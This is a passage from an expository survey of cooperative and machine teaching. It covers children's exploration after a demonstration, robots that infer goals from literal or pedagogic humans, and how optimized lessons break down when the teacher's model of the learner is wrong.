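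In simulations with random tables of 100 demonstrations and 100 hypotheses, Wang and colleagues altered 3 percent of the entries in one party's table. Success fell less with full scaling than with a single step of reasoning, and the advantage grew with larger tables. They also derived a formula that lets a party who discovers the disagreement correct its plan without starting over. The formula worked very well for errors in the table but only modestly for errors in the starting probabilities. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) covers teaching over many rounds, where the parties may start with different tables and different prior beliefs.

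These results apply to a teacher and a learner who both reason in the prescribed way and differ only in the numbers they start from. They don't cover a learner who reasons about the teacher differently or not at all.

### Do people reason this deeply?

One objection is that nobody thinks through 49 rounds of "the teacher knows that I know". Shafto and colleagues accept that explicit recursion would be extremely demanding, but reply that the equations describe the result of the reasoning, which people may reach in another way. For example, someone who has taught a concept may remember which examples seemed useful and later, as a learner, recognize those examples without calculating anything about the teacher's mind.

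The experiments fit this suggestion. In both the rectangle game and the causal game, people who had taught first matched the model's predictions more fully as learners, while people without that practice matched only some of them. But this counts against the model as a general account of learners, because most students haven't taught the subject they are learning.

Another possible reply is that depth matters less than it seems, because the first round often produces much of the benefit. In the toy example, the first round cuts the learner's doubt from 1/3 to 1/5, and the second cuts it only to 1/7. An experiment would need many participants to distinguish 80 percent confidence from 86 percent, and people's starting beliefs are uncertain enough to hide the difference.

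Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in data from Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013). A speaker sees three apples and says that some of them are red, and listeners bet on how many are. Both the full model and a one-step model reproduce the inference that not all are red. To fit the bets, the one-step model needs a power of 3.4 and assumes that each apple has a 62 percent chance of being red, while the full model works with any power and assumes 82 percent. The data therefore can't establish how deeply the listeners reasoned, because a different starting belief can make up for fewer rounds of reasoning.

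The two models differ more clearly on number words. If "two of the apples are red" literally means "at least two", one step of reasoning conveys the intended number only half the time on average, while full reasoning always does. People normally understand "two" as exactly two, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence for the full model. But listeners may instead have learned that people use the word this way.

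Wang and colleagues also prove that the teacher doesn't need to know how deeply the learner reasons in order to find the fixed point. A teacher who carries the reasoning all the way through will reach the same plan whether they start by imagining a literal learner or one a round further along, because in both cases they are scaling a version of the same table. That plan can still be wrong for a learner who stops early. For example, a literal learner who sees "one" still gives the two-function toy a probability of 1/3, however carefully the teacher chose the demonstration.

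## What learners infer from what a teacher leaves out

The pedagogical learner in the toy example takes a single demonstration as a sign that there is nothing else to find. This saves time if the teacher has shown everything, but otherwise the learner may never look for what the teacher left out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) call this the "double-edged sword of pedagogy" because teaching helps people learn what the teacher shows but makes them less likely to discover the rest.

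### One demonstration, four functions

Bonawitz and colleagues tested the idea on 85 children between four and six years old at a science museum. They built a toy from colored plastic pipes with four functions that weren't obvious. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. A button hidden in one end of a blue tube lit up the other end, a small pad played notes, and a pair of black tubes contained mirrors that reversed the child's reflection. The children met the toy in one of four ways:

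- **Pedagogical** (25 children). The experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak again.
- **Interrupted** (20 children). She did the same, but broke off right after the demonstration because she had forgotten to write something down.
- **Naive** (20 children). She said she had just found the toy, set off the squeak as if by accident, acted surprised and did it again.
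- **Baseline** (20 children). She looked at the toy with the child but didn't make it do anything.

In every condition, she then encouraged the child to play and "figure out how this toy works", and walked away. Coders watched the videos and counted how many different kinds of action each child tried, so seven pulls on a tube counted as one.

| Condition | Play time | Kinds of action | Kinds of action in the first minute | Share of play time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
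|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 119 s | 4.0 | 3.2 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.3 | 3.8 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 s | 5.9 | 4.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 s | 6.2 | 4.2 | – | 1.15 |

The pedagogical group differed significantly from the other groups on every measure. The controls rule out several simpler explanations. Children in the interrupted and naive groups also saw the squeak but found about as many other functions as the baseline group, so seeing it doesn't by itself narrow play. The taught children tried fewer things even in the first minute, so they didn't just get bored sooner. The odd events in the interrupted and naive conditions probably didn't make those children more curious, because the baseline children saw nothing odd and explored just as much.

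The interrupted condition is the most informative control because the experimenter gave those children the same attention, words and demonstration as the pedagogical group. They differed only in having a reason to think she might have shown them more. But Bonawitz and colleagues compared the pedagogical group only with the other groups combined. In the first minute, the interrupted group tried just 0.6 more kinds of action than the pedagogical group, and the combined test can't establish whether that gap is reliable.

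### Overhearing someone else's lesson

If children reason about why a teacher chose a demonstration, their conclusions should depend on whom she is teaching, because a good teacher fits the lesson to what the learner already knows. A child who overhears a lesson for another child can treat it as complete, but a lesson for an adult may leave out things that adults know or don't care about.

In a second experiment, 64 children of the same age saw the squeak in one of four new situations. In three of them, the experimenter taught the child directly, taught another child about two meters away, or taught the child's parent at that distance. In the fourth, she walked off with the toy and squeaked it for her own pleasure, saying "I like to make my toy squeak".

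| Who the demonstration was for | Kinds of action | Share of play time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| The child's parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| The experimenter herself | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children explored less after a lesson directed at them or at another child than in the other two conditions. This counts against the idea that eye contact and direct address alone put children into a special learning mode. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule out that children paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent, but they note that children were equally likely to learn the squeak in both cases.

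### Noticing that a teacher left something out

Restricted play has at least two possible explanations. The child may believe that the toy does only one thing, or that squeaking it is the proper way to play. Bonawitz and colleagues' equations are consistent with both, but studies in which children judge the teacher help distinguish between them.

In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) had six- and seven-year-olds watch a puppet teacher demonstrate one function of a toy to a learner who didn't know the toy. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. The demonstration was the same, but children rated the teacher lower when the toy had other functions. Children who took the lesson only as a rule about proper play would have had little reason to lower their rating.

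Children also compensated for the omission. When the same teacher later demonstrated one function of a new toy, children who had seen the incomplete lesson explored it more broadly than those who had seen a complete lesson. In terms of the theory, they stopped assuming that this teacher shows everything.

Younger children are worse at spotting omissions. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) asked children to rate a fully informative teacher and an under-informative one. Six- and seven-year-olds told the two apart whichever they saw first, but four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first. Children that young already restrict their play after a lesson, yet they may not recognize an incomplete lesson until they have seen a complete one.

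### Does the effect hold up elsewhere?

Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) repeated the first experiment with 77 American two-year-olds and a felt toy that beeped, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*. After a lesson, the children spent 66 percent of their play time on the beeper, compared with 48 percent after an interrupted lesson and 47 percent after an apparent accident. They also tried fewer kinds of action than the other three groups. Few two-year-olds can have learned from school that a teacher's demonstration is complete.

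A second experiment compared 30 children from a large American city with 36 from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults rarely teach small children explicitly and instead expect them to learn by watching. The experimenter either taught the child how to make the beep or made it absentmindedly during a phone call. American children tried an average of 2.9 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.5 after the phone call, while Mayan children tried 4.2 and 5.4. Shneidman and colleagues found no significant difference between the cultures in the size of the effect, though with 15 to 19 children in each group they could easily have missed one.

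Experience may matter. Among the 17 Mayan children who received the lesson, the older half spent 85 percent of their play time on the beeper and the younger half 49 percent, while age made no difference among the Americans. In another experiment, *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age* (Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward, 2016) found that Mayan infants' imitation didn't depend on whether an adult taught them or they just watched. American infants imitated more if an adult had addressed them directly on their first visit.

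The largest recent replication only partly succeeded. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian preschoolers with a new four-function toy and varied which function the experimenter showed. Children who saw a complete lesson tried fewer kinds of action than those who saw an interrupted one (4.4 against 6.2) and found fewer of the other functions (0.72 against 1.34). The planned comparison of functions found between the lesson group and the other experimental groups was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the difference from an untaught baseline group was. Play time hardly varied between conditions.

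A demonstration can increase exploration when children would otherwise explore little. *The Pedagogy of Discovery* (Kittredge, Klahr and Fisher, 2015) cites a study by van Schijndel and colleagues in which a demonstration reduced spontaneous exploration at one museum exhibit but increased it at another, which children seldom explored on their own.

### What a teacher can do about it

A teacher who can't show everything can tell learners that there may be more to find. Kittredge and colleagues asked children aged four to seven to find toy animals in a miniature forest full of hiding places. After an adult said "Here's how you can find animals" and found a lizard, children found fewer animals in other kinds of hiding place than children who had seen no demonstration. When the adult added that "there could be lots of other ways to find animals", children did about as well as those who had seen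 no demonstration.

The evidence that that extra sentence helps is weak. In the first experiment, children who heard it did only marginally better than children who saw the plain demonstration, and in the second they did no better. Neutral wording didn't help either, since children also found fewer animals in other places when the adult only said "Look", gasped and said "see?"

A teacher can also ask a question. In *Questioning supports effective transmission of knowledge and increased exploratory learning*, Yu, Landrum and colleagues (2018) studied 180 children aged four to six. A knowledgeable teacher either told the child to push a button and demonstrated it, or asked "What happens if you push this button?" Both methods taught the button's function, but children who heard the question explored more and discovered more of the toy's other functions. The question worked just as well when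 the child overheard the teacher asking someone else. When a person who didn't know the toy asked the same question, children were less likely to learn what the button did.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's choice to ask rather than tell. A child who wonders why she asked may conclude that there is more to find. But the teacher pressed the button only in the instruction condition, so the conditions differed in two ways. The result may instead depend on the child making the discovery.

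In one condition of Zsoldos and Király's experiment, the child played until they found a function, and the experimenter then said "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent 53 percent of their later play on that function, about the same as children who had watched a demonstration, but they tried 5.8 kinds of action, compared with 4.4 in the demonstration group. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching doesn't restrict exploration if children find the evidence themselves. Their data also allow a less favorable reading. When they analyzed all four experimental groups by type of instruction, teaching reduced the variety of actions overall, and accounting for whether children were shown the function or found it themselves didn't improve the fit. They also replaced ten children in the discovery conditions who wouldn't explore or couldn't find anything, which a teacher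 can't do.

Questions have also shown benefits outside toy experiments. Daubert, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers*, replaced some of the instruction in storybooks with questions and found better causal learning. Chwee, in *Effects of Pedagogical Questioning on Singaporean Young Children's Learning of Novel Categories*, found no benefit when 30 children had to learn the difference between two kinds of robot. This is weak evidence that questions don't help, because children who heard the exact rule from the teacher didn't do significantly better either. With seven or eight children per group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

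Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) found that children change their answers when someone who knows the right answer neutrally repeats the question. The repeated question contains no new information about the subject, but a child can infer from it that the first answer was wrong. A teacher who repeats a question only to check how sure the child is may lead the child to abandon a correct answer.

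Finally, a teacher can admit to not knowing everything. This should weaken the learner's conclusion that there is nothing else to find, because that conclusion depends on the teacher being knowledgeable. The naive groups in the toy experiments did explore more. Sebree (2026), in *Flexible Minds in Context*, an undergraduate thesis with 220 children, compared "This is how my toy works" with "I wonder how this toy works". The experimenter turned on a light either by pressing a button or by waving a finger in the air. Children explored more after the surprising wave, and the "I wonder" wording amplified that response. Children with better self-control were more sensitive to both the wording and the action.

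When a teacher admits ignorance, children may also pay less attention to what the teacher does know. In the first museum experiment, the naive group spent 38 percent of its play time on the squeaker, compared with 68 percent for the taught group. A teacher who knows the subject would also have to pretend not to. As a different compromise, Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore first and teaching them afterwards.

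### When teacher and learner misjudge each other

In the toy experiments, the experimenter misled the children on purpose. Often nobody intends to mislead, but the two parties make different assumptions about what the examples are for. A pedagogical learner may read a message into examples that nobody chose for teaching, as some people did with the random lines in Shafto and colleagues' experiment. A literal learner misses what a careful teacher implies.

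Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot that learns what a person wants by watching does worse when it mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching or teaching for ordinary behavior. Suppose the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and gives even odds that they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere picks either route at random, while a person who is trying to teach the robot always takes the grass. When the robot sees someone on the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3 if it assumes the person is just going somewhere, and at 1 if it assumes the person is teaching.

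One way to score the robot is by the squared difference between its belief and the truth, averaged over both possibilities. Lower is better:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogical robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person is teaching | 0.06 | 0 |
| The person is just walking | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The pedagogical robot has both the best and the worst result. In this example, it does better on average only if more than 60 percent of people are teaching.

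Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these four results is the same in any task where the person and the robot share a goal, apart from possible ties. The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogical robot responds as well as possible to a person who is teaching, so with that person it does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. A person who teaches is trying to help the literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with them as with someone who isn't teaching.
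3. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a person who isn't teaching, so with that person it does at least as well as the pedagogical robot.

A robot never does worse by taking a teacher literally than by treating a non-teacher as a teacher. A robot that takes a teacher literally still gets some benefit from the teacher's effort, while one that mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher gets no such help and acts on a message the person didn't intend. This argument assumes that people who try to teach make things easier for a literal learner, which clumsy teachers may not.

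Milli and Dragan tested this on real behavior by reusing demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid to a goal, and each of three tile colors was either safe or deducted points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colors and loop over them. A simulated robot then had to infer which colors were safe.

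As the proof predicts, the pedagogical robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogical one with people who were teaching, which the proof doesn't predict, although the difference wasn't significant. Earlier researchers had tuned the pedagogical robot's model of teaching to these same demonstrations.

One reason is that not everyone who is supposed to teach does so in the way the model predicts. The pedagogical model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people who were supposed to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogical robot would still have been ahead, so the real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

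A more accurate model of people didn't fix the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogical robot a blend of the two models, which predicted the demonstrations far better, but the robot inferred the safe colors no more accurately. They show with a small example that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for working out the goal behind it. An action is equally common under two goals, so the accurate model can't use it to tell them apart. One of the goals happens to come up twice as often in the data, but the robot isn't given this information. A model that wrongly links the action to that goal therefore guesses the goal correctly more often. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach, rather than robots that read more into people's behavior.

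## What goes wrong when the learner model is wrong

Milli and Dragan's robot could misjudge only one thing, whether the person meant to teach it. A teacher can be wrong about much more, including what the learner believes at the start, how quickly it changes its mind, which rules it considers and what it notices. *Model misspecification* is any difference between the learner model and the real learner. Misspecification tends to harm an optimized lesson more than an ordinary one.

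### Why optimized lessons are fragile

Every example in a smallest teaching set is necessary. In the two-example lesson for a cut-off, a learner that misses "701: yes" is left with 300 gaps where the cut-off could be. By contrast, a learner that misses one of a thousand random examples usually loses very little.

Optimization also tailors lessons to peculiarities of the assumed learner. For example, nine copies of the item 1/3, labeled "yes", give the support vector machine from the earlier table a weight of exactly 3. The same nine copies produce a weight of only 1.5 if the learner uses ridge regression with the same preference for small weights, and 1.2 if it uses logistic regression.

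The same thing happens on a larger scale in *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images. An optimizer adjusts the images so that one particular neural network learns as much as possible from them. *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Two of the methods it covers, MTT and DSA, give these accuracies when networks train on just 100 synthetic images:

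| Method | ConvNet3, the network assumed in the optimization | ResNet18 | AlexNet | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 64.3% | 46.4% | 34.2% | 50.3% |
| DSA | 52.1% | 42.8% | 35.9% | 43.2% |

Some of the drop may be unrelated to the optimization, because the other networks might learn less from any 100 images. The comparison between the methods is more informative, since MTT leads by 12 percentage points on the assumed network but by only 3 on average on the others. Most of its advantage therefore depends on having the right learner. *DIVER* (2026) still calls poor transfer between networks a "critical limitation" of such methods.

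### Five kinds of mistake

A teacher's mistakes about a learner fall roughly into five groups:

| What the teacher gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Prior belief | The learner holds its initial guess less firmly than the teacher thinks |
| Learning rate | Each example changes the learner more than the teacher expects |
| Hypothesis class | The learner thinks the "yes" points may stop again further along the line |
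| Features | The learner attends to color when the teacher has shape in mind |
| Perception, memory and reasoning | The learner confuses similar items, forgets some, or misjudges which rules they fit |

The groups overlap. For example, a learner that gives its initial guess the weight of r observations moves 1/(r + 1) of the way toward the first example it sees, so a mistake about the strength of the prior is also a mistake about the learning rate.

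A mistake about the hypothesis class may take only one extra example to fix once the teacher thinks of it. If the learner allows for an upper limit on the "yes" points, the lesson "700: no, 701: yes" leaves 300 rules, one for each place where the "yes" points could end. A third example, "1,000: yes", eliminates all but the right one. The optimizer would have removed that example because it adds nothing under the assumed hypothesis class.

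### Three lessons that backfire

In the earlier bus example, a single day with a 5-minute delay moves the learner's estimate to the true average of 1 minute if its belief in a punctual bus has the weight of four observations. If that belief has the weight of only a quarter of an observation, the same day moves the estimate to 5/1.25 = 4 minutes, which is further from the truth than the starting estimate of 0. A typical day with a 1-minute delay would have moved it to 0.8 minutes.

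Repeating a lesson helps this learner only when the lesson is a typical day. Four typical days bring its estimate to 0.94 and ten bring it to 0.98, but repeating the 5-minute day moves the estimate closer to 5.

More generally, suppose the teacher assumes a prior weight of r′ when the true weight is r, and spreads the correction over n examples. With a target of t and an initial guess of m, the learner misses the target by

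(r′ − r)(t − m) / (n + r)

With n typical examples, the learner falls short by r(t − m)/(n + r). The tuned lesson is therefore better as long as r′, the teacher's estimate of the learner's stubbornness, is less than twice the true value r. A teacher whose estimate is more than twice r would do better to use typical examples. Underestimating r is safer, because a partial correction is still better than none.

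Gradient descent has a similar limit. The teacher of the one-weight learner chooses an item x with x² = 1/s′, where s′ is the assumed step size. If the true step size is s, each example multiplies the learner's error by 1 − s/s′:

| True step size divided by assumed step size | Error left after one example | Error left after ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
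| 1.5 | 50%, on the other side of the target | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100%, on the other side | 100% |
| 3 | 200%, on the other side | About 1,000 times the original error |

Repeated lessons converge only if the learner's true step size is less than twice what the teacher assumes. Overestimating the step size only slows learning, but underestimating it by half or more makes the lesson useless or harmful. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) imposes the same limit on its teacher. If the step size varies randomly with mean s and standard deviation σ, the paper's limit on x² falls from 2/s to 2s/(s² + σ²), so an unpredictable learner needs smaller examples.

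The third failure occurs when the teacher doesn't account for errors in the learner's perception. Suppose the learner sees each point on the 1,000-point line with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The teacher shows 700 labeled "no" and 701 labeled "yes". In 44 percent of cases, the learner sees the "yes" to the left of the "no", so no cut-off it considers fits both examples. If the teacher shows 691 and 710 instead, this happens in less than half a percent of cases. The wider spacing tells a learner with perfect sight less, because the boundary could lie in any of 19 gaps between neighboring points instead of one. But if that learner puts the boundary midway between the two examples, as a support vector machine does, it still places it correctly between 700 and 701.

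Something similar may explain why clumps of lines near the boundary taught people so poorly in Patil and colleagues' experiment.

### Learners that reason unreliably

Most theories of teaching assume that a learner can tell whether an example fits a rule. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops this assumption because people and language models sometimes get this wrong. For instance, a teacher who wants to convey "numbers ending in 7" might use 27, labeled "yes", to rule out "prime numbers". A learner who thinks 27 is prime will keep the prime rule. The number 13, labeled "no", is a safer example because people rarely forget that 13 is prime.

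Telle and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model, because stronger models hardly ever make the mistakes in question. They asked the model whether each number up to 1,000 was divisible by 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17, asking 20 times for each divisor. They then used single numbers as lessons, asking the model 100 times for each one which of the five divisors it had. When the lesson was a number that had rarely caused mistakes in the first round, the model's error rate was always below 10 percent and often zero. A teacher who ignored such mistakes could pick numbers with error rates above 50 percent, and sometimes 100 percent.

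This is a weak test of teaching because the question in the lesson is nearly the same as the one in the check. When the model had to combine two numbers to find the answer, the link between the two kinds of error was weaker but still positive.

### Mistakes that stay small and mistakes that compound

In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied which mistakes a teacher can make and still teach well. Their learner keeps a score for every rule it considers. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η. It then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. η is the learning rate, and at η = 1 a single contradiction eliminates a rule, as in the classic theory. The teacher wants the shortest lesson that brings the learner's expected error down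 to ε.

The simplest case has the right rule and one wrong rule, which mislabels every item. After k examples,

odds on the wrong rule = starting odds × (1 − η)^k

A mistake about η compounds because it enters this formula once per example, whereas a mistake about the starting odds enters only once, however long the lesson is.

For mistakes about the prior, Devidze and colleagues prove a bound that holds in every problem of this type. If the teacher's estimate of each rule's starting score lies between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, the learner's error is at most

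ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

Estimates that are up to 50 percent too high or too low can at most triple the error. They also don't lengthen the lesson much, since it is never longer than the one a fully informed teacher would need to reach an error of ε/3.

This result is compatible with the bus example, where a wrong prior ruined the lesson. The bound is useful only if the teacher's estimate of the learner's prior is off by at most a small factor for every hypothesis. If daily delays have a standard deviation of 1 minute, the teacher's assumed prior gives an average delay of 4 minutes less than a trillionth of the probability that the learner's real prior gives it, so the bound is not useful here.

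For the learning rate, Devidze and colleagues prove that no such general bound exists. Suppose η is 0.5, but the teacher assumes it is 0.6 and targets an error of 0.1 percent. Their construction starts the learner with odds of about two billion to one in favor of the wrong rule. The teacher calculates that 31 examples will reduce these odds to 1 in 1,000, but the examples reduce them only to about even, and the learner is wrong half the time.

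The failure is this severe only because the mistake compounds over a long lesson. If the learner started with even odds, the same teacher would stop after eight examples, and the learner's error would be 0.4 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A modest mistake about the learning rate is therefore dangerous mainly when the learner starts with a strong false belief.

A teacher who underestimates the learning rate η gives too many examples. In the case with two rules, when η is 0.5, a teacher who believes it is 0.4 gives about a third more examples than the learner needs, and one who believes it is 0.1 gives more than six times as many as needed.

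In Devidze and colleagues' simulations, most of the damage came from stopping at the wrong time rather than from picking the wrong examples. They suggest measuring the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop, a form of feedback that the next section covers.

A teacher may also have labels for only some of the items. If those items are a random sample, the learner's error stays low, but the lesson can get much longer. In one illustration, two examples at the edge of the data are enough to identify the target, and a teacher who lacks those two needs six. To exclude such cases, Devidze and colleagues make three assumptions:

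- Every set of examples the teacher might want has a close substitute in the sample.
- Swapping examples for close substitutes changes only a few of the labels that any rule gives them.
- The learning rate η is below 1.

The last two assumptions also let the teacher tolerate small mistakes about the features the learner sees. Suppose a rule gives different labels under the teacher's and the learner's views of the features on at most j examples of a lesson. The bound on the learner's error then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η)^j. For j = 2, the factor is 4 when η is 0.5 and 100 when η is 0.9. At η = 1 there is no bound, because the learner eliminates a rule after one contradiction, so a single misperceived example can eliminate the right rule.

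These guarantees can be loose. The simulations use 67 rules that are equally likely at the start. With that many rules, the bound on error for missing labels exceeds 100 percent once the teacher's estimates of the rules' error rates are off by 1.5 percentage points.

The simulations, in which learners had to tell moths from butterflies using 160 images, were more encouraging than the bounds. Teaching still worked well when the teacher had a distorted prior, only half of the labels, or noisy features, but mistakes about the learning rate led to large errors or very long lessons. Every simulated learner followed the assumed updating rule, and the teacher was wrong only about the rule's settings or the data, so the study doesn't cover people who learn by some other rule.

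### When teacher and learner see different things

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that imitate a teacher but can't see everything the teacher cares about. For example, a human driver may react to the meaning of a situation, while an autonomous car learning from that driver receives only camera images and distance readings.

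Their smallest example is a row of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points per step. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to be there as often as the teacher is. The best behavior is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 points per step in the long run. Going left and alternating between the first two cells earns −0.75, but the learner spends exactly as much time in the middle cell either way, so it can't tell from the demonstration which of the two to do.

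Suppose the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns only 0.25. The learner could also match this by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its left, which earns −0.25. In the worst case, the learner does better after watching this mediocre demonstration than after watching the best one. If the learner is equally likely to go either way, it earns 0 on average after either demonstration. If it would have gone the same way as the teacher anyway, it earns half a point less per step after the mediocre demonstration.

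Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity called *teaching risk*. Let w list how much each feature is worth, scaled to length 1. Then

teaching risk = the maximum of ⟨w, v⟩ over all v of length at most 1 that are invisible to the learner

where ⟨w, v⟩ is the value of a change v in the features. The risk is 0 if the learner sees every difference that matters and 1 if it sees none. In the five-cell example it is 1, because the only cell the learner recognizes is worth nothing. If the learner could also recognize the rightmost cell, the risk would fall to 0.77, and with both end cells it would fall to 0.45.

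Suppose the learner matches a demonstration perfectly as far as it can see. The gap between its performance and the teacher's is then at most the teaching risk times the largest possible difference between two behaviors, measured by how often each feature occurs. Giving the learner new features can lower the teaching risk, but better demonstrations can't. This may mean adding a sensor to a car or pointing out something a person had overlooked.

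In simulated grid worlds, Haug and colleagues' teacher repeatedly added the feature that lowered the risk most. Learners did clearly better than with randomly chosen features, and nearly as well as with a teacher that simulated the whole learning process for each candidate feature. That simulation takes far more computation and requires knowing the learner's algorithm.

The teacher in this scheme still has to know what the learner can't see. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) considers a teacher that doesn't know which constraints limit the learner's behavior. Without feedback, such a teacher generally can't do better than one that ignores the constraints.

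### Building tolerance into a fixed lesson

A teacher who suspects the model is wrong but can't observe the learner has a few options, and the bus example shows their drawbacks. Suppose the learner's initial belief has a weight of either 4, as the original model assumed, or 0.25. The true average delay is 1 minute.

| Lesson | Final estimate if the weight is 4 | Final estimate if the weight is 0.25 |
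|---|---|---|
| One day with a 5-minute delay, the original lesson | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| One typical day, with a 1-minute delay | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One day with a 2-minute delay, the best single example for the worst case | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| One day with a 1.47-minute delay, the best single example on average | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| 40 typical days | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 40 days with an average delay of 1.1 minutes | 1.00 | 1.09 |

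Giving more examples is the most reliable option here. After forty examples, the prior has so little influence that a mistake about it hardly matters, and the teacher can even keep the small correction for the original model. If that model was right, 39 of the examples were unnecessary. The excess can be much larger. In Zhu's example with three outcomes, the lesson that overwhelms the learner's prior has 3,215 examples, while the lesson that takes teaching effort into account has ten.

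An extra example can make a lesson worse if the learner permanently discards a rule after one apparent mismatch. Telle and colleagues give a small case with two rules and two examples. The learner misjudges whether a rule fits 10 percent of the time on the first example and 20 percent of the time on the second. The first example alone teaches the target rule with probability 0.81, and the second alone with probability 0.64. Given both, a learner that picks the rule with the most matches succeeds with probability 0.89. But a learner that discards rules is left with only the right one with probability 0.71, which is lower than with the first example alone. Telle and colleagues prove that more examples never hurt the learner that counts matches, as long as its error rate on each example is below one half and is the same for every rule.

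*Worst-case design* means choosing the lesson whose worst result across a set of possible learners is least bad. In the bus example, it reduces the largest possible miss from 3 minutes to 0.6. But if the original model was right, the learner ends up at 0.4 instead of 1.

The method works better when the teacher can repeat the lesson. Suppose a gradient-descent learner's step size is somewhere between 0.005 and 0.02. The item 10 is ideal for a step size of 0.01, but it makes a learner with a step size of 0.02 swing back and forth forever. An item of about 8.9 removes at least 40 percent of the error each time for any step size in the range. If the step size is actually 0.01, the teacher needs three examples instead of one to bring the error below 1 percent of its original size. Yeo and colleagues describe a more cautious choice, tuning the item to the fastest learner. Here that item is about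 7.1, which never overshoots but removes only a quarter of the slowest learner's error each time.

The classic teaching dimension is also a worst-case design, and it can require a very large number of examples, as in the earlier case where teaching "none of them" took 100. The number a worst-case design needs depends mainly on how many kinds of learner the teacher wants the lessons to work for.

The teacher can also choose the lesson with the lowest average error across the possible learner models, weighting each model by its probability. If the two prior weights in the bus example are equally likely, the single example with the lowest average squared error is a delay of 1.47 minutes. Even a teacher who is 90 percent sure of the original model should use 2.6 minutes instead of 5, because the 5-minute example produces such a large error in the remaining cases. If the original model was right,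 the 2.6-minute example leaves the learner at 0.52.

Averaging over possible learners depends on assigning them the right probabilities. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher that watches a simulated learner move through a simple grid and infers its goal and how far it can see. The teacher then chooses a demonstration in a larger grid, with a penalty for longer demonstrations. Tailored demonstrations worked best when the teacher had an accurate model of how learners behave. But when the teacher had an imprecise model and limited observations, the demonstration that was best on average over all learners did better than the one the teacher chose. The teacher already averaged over its uncertainty about the learner, so presumably the imprecise model gave it the wrong probabilities.

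### Is a rough model good enough?

Wang and colleagues prove that cooperative communication is robust to small disagreements between agents. They conclude that it is robust even between "quite different agents", such as parents and children or humans and machines, but their proof does not cover large disagreements. In their own three-by-three example, changing a single entry was enough to mislead the learner most of the time.

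Experiments give better support. In the line-length study, lines spread evenly over the whole range taught people about as well as the computed optimum. In Haug and colleagues' grid worlds, learners often did well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, so the theoretical bound was usually too pessimistic. This was especially true when the learner had plenty of time to collect rewards, because it then only had to find one good place, even a distant one.

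In Atkinson's vocabulary experiment, lessons chosen using a model that treated all words as equally hard taught far less than lessons chosen using the full model, but still far more than random practice. A rough model may therefore be better than none, but much worse than an accurate one.

Whether a rough model of the learner is enough depends first on the kind of mistake it contains. If the teacher has misjudged a quantity, such as the strength of a prior, further typical examples will usually correct the result. But more examples of the same kind won't help a learner that can't see a relevant feature or doesn't consider the right rule. A rough model is also enough only if one misleading or misunderstood example doesn't make the learner rule out the target permanently.

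A lesson built from extreme examples, or from as few examples as possible, needs an accurate model of the learner. A rough model is adequate if the teacher can use a larger set of varied, fairly typical examples and doesn't need the learner to reach the target exactly.

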